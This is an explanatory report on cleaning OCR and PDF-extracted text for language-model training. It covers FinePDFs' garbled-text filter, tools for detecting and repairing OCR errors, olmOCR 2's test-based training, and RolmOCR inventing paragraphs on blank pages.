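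One possible reason is that the tests miss the harm. Hugging Face notes that none of them requires expert knowledge, and a garbled formula or chemical name would matter most for questions at that level. Scores did change with the filter for school material, so the tests can detect some differences between corpora, but that filter favors the subjects they cover. The team also doubted the tests in another experiment, where deleting every table from Docling's output gave the best results. Only two of the tasks required reading a table, so the team kept the tables and cleaned just the faulty ones.

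The filter may also have discarded too much good text. A long report with one garbled line scores 0, and one with a few stray spaces scores 2, so both fall below the cutoff. The filter probably discards technical documents most often, because their equations and tables are difficult to extract. Losing them could cancel any benefit from removing the garbage. The experiment may understate the harm, because both models trained on the same number of tokens, while a developer who applied this filter to a whole corpus would also have far less text to train on.

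Finally, the garbled text may have been too sparse to matter. Ru and colleagues found that 5% random tokens did very little harm, and even if many PDFs contain some garbage, it could easily make up less than 5% of all tokens. The filter would also have missed some of it. The scoring model reads the first 2,048 tokens of a document and, if the document has more than 10,000 characters, the last 2,048 as well, then keeps the higher score, so a paper with a clean opening and a garbled appendix could pass. One document in 20 has more than about 68,000 characters, and the model would read at most roughly a quarter of each of these.

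The most likely explanations seem to be that the damage is sparse and that filtering also removes good text, since the scoring rules make that loss almost unavoidable. A better experiment would remove only the documents that score near 0 and compare the result with that of removing the same number of clean documents on similar subjects. Others could run this experiment because the scoring model is available in Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* collection.

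The final English corpus went through a milder filter, which may well have removed documents that were in font cipher from beginning to end. Hugging Face built it mainly to remove spam PDFs, which imitate a free book but contain little besides search keywords. Under the scoring instructions, both these PDFs and completely garbled text get a 0. Removing everything that scored below 1 cut the number of English documents by 13.8%. Hugging Face didn't use the filter for other languages.

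### Why talkie's result was so different

Hugging Face's filter changed which documents the model saw as well as the quality of the text, so its failure doesn't necessarily contradict the large loss that talkie's makers measured with conventional OCR. They compared transcriptions of the same works, which meant that only the quality of the text changed.

The amount of damage also differed. All of the text in talkie's lowest-scoring condition came from conventional OCR, whereas about three quarters of the files in FinePDFs that yielded text never went through Hugging Face's OCR step. Removing imperfect documents from a mostly clean corpus may improve a model only a little, even if training on nothing but bad scans makes it much worse.

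Hugging Face's comparison of extraction tools is closer to the talkie experiment, because each tool processed the same documents. The quality of extraction did affect the results in this comparison. It is harder to tell by how much, because Hugging Face ranked the models on each group of tasks and averaged the ranks, which don't show how large the gaps between scores were.

These results are evidence for repairing damaged text rather than discarding the documents that contain it. Simple cleaning rules recovered more than half of talkie's loss without discarding any books. A direct test for FinePDFs would be to take the documents that scored 0, extract them again with a better method, and train one model on each version.

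### Finding the damaged words

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for finding damaged text so that it can be repaired. The corpus contains about two trillion tokens of openly licensed text, nearly half of it from old books and newspapers.

Their quickest tool, OCRoscope, uses the fact that a language identifier can recognize a long text despite many errors but is easily confused by a short one. It works like this:

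1. Identify the language of the whole document.
2. Move through the document seven words at a time, overlapping, and identify the language of each short sequence.
3. Calculate the share of sequences that match the document's language. A low share suggests bad OCR.

Langlais and colleagues chose an older language identifier because it makes more errors on noisy text. Their example is a French newspaper from January 1793. The identifier was more than 99% confident that the passage was French, but it couldn't recognize the seven-word sequence "n k M p v riote Thorild". It failed on 41% of the sequences, for a quality score of 59%. The French national library's estimate for the document was 85%, but that figure is the share of valid words. If 15% of words were wrong at random, 68% of seven-word sequences would contain at least one error, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

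OCRoscope covers more than 80 languages and needs no correct version of the text, so it is suitable for sorting large collections. It is less accurate on documents with few errors. For those, Langlais and colleagues trained OCRerrcr (a plausible misreading of "OCRerror"), a model with 400 million parameters, on about 1,000 documents in which people had marked the errors. It labels each token as right or wrong. In a sentence containing "approach cer", "passed irom her presence" and "tho plains", it marks "cer", "irom" and "tho" as wrong.

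A developer who knows which words are wrong can repair or delete a bad passage and keep the rest of the document, which a single score of 0 doesn't allow. But both tools can detect only errors that make the text look wrong. OCRoscope would classify "vegetative electron microscopy" as good English, and OCRerrcr would probably not mark a misread year.

Langlais and colleagues trained another model, OCRonos, to make the repairs. It can turn `app ropriate morta litytables` into "appropriate mortality tables". They say it rarely changes correct words but may rewrite badly damaged passages instead of correcting them. They recommend it when the original PDF is missing or too damaged to read again. General models such as GPT-3.5 sometimes switched to another language when given noisy text, so Langlais and colleagues trained OCRonos to avoid this.

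### Reading the page again

If the page image survives, a developer can run newer OCR instead. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes a model trained on small pass-or-fail tests, such as whether one sentence comes before another. The paper argues that measures like the character error rate are a poor guide to reading order, because they can penalize a harmless change in a caption's position yet give partial credit to text with its passages in the wrong order.

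Writing such tests by hand took hours, so Poznanski and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 recreate real pages as web pages and generated the tests from the HTML. Claude's misreadings did no harm, because the model learned from images of the recreated pages, and the HTML recorded exactly what those pages contained. The method produced 30,381 tests from 2,186 pages.

The method, combined with averaging several trained versions of the model, raised the share of tests passed on their benchmark from 78.5% to 82.4%. On pages with several columns, the share rose from 77.3% to 83.7%. On old scans, it reached only 47.7%, and the best system in their comparison reached 50.4%. Rereading old documents with these models will therefore probably introduce a substantial number of new errors.

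### Paragraphs from blank pages

One new error in FinePDFs came from RolmOCR, which sometimes produced several paragraphs of fluent prose for pages that were blank or had only graphics. For one page with some decorative handwriting, it wrote about "the intricate web of relationships" in society and the need for sustainable communities.

Hugging Face's team discovered the problem by reading samples of the output. It estimates that about 0.1% of pages were affected. If that means pages that went through OCR, and the files averaged 12.9 pages, the total would be about four million pages. Checking every page image with another model would have cost too much, but the team noticed that the invented text always began with "The". It used this to narrow the search:

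1. Select the pages whose text begins with "The" in this way.
2. Show each page image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and ask whether the page is blank or contains only graphics.
3. If so, delete the text.

The search finds only the pattern the team had noticed. An invented paragraph that began with "This", or an invented sentence on a page with some real text, would have stayed in the corpus. The second model might also repeat some of the first one's mistakes, because Reducto made RolmOCR by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

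A bug in olmOCR suggests a cause. Poznanski and colleagues found that the program feeding pages to their first model during training had skipped all the blank ones, so the model invented text when given one. RolmOCR was trained on the same set of pages, according to Hugging Face's *reducto/RolmOCR (Quantized)*, a copy of its documentation. If Reducto's training also skipped the blank pages, that would explain the behavior, but Hugging Face doesn't identify a cause.

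Poznanski and colleagues fixed the bug and retrained olmOCR. Its overall benchmark score stayed at 78.5%, presumably because the benchmark contains few or no blank pages. Someone comparing the two scores could not have told which version invented text.
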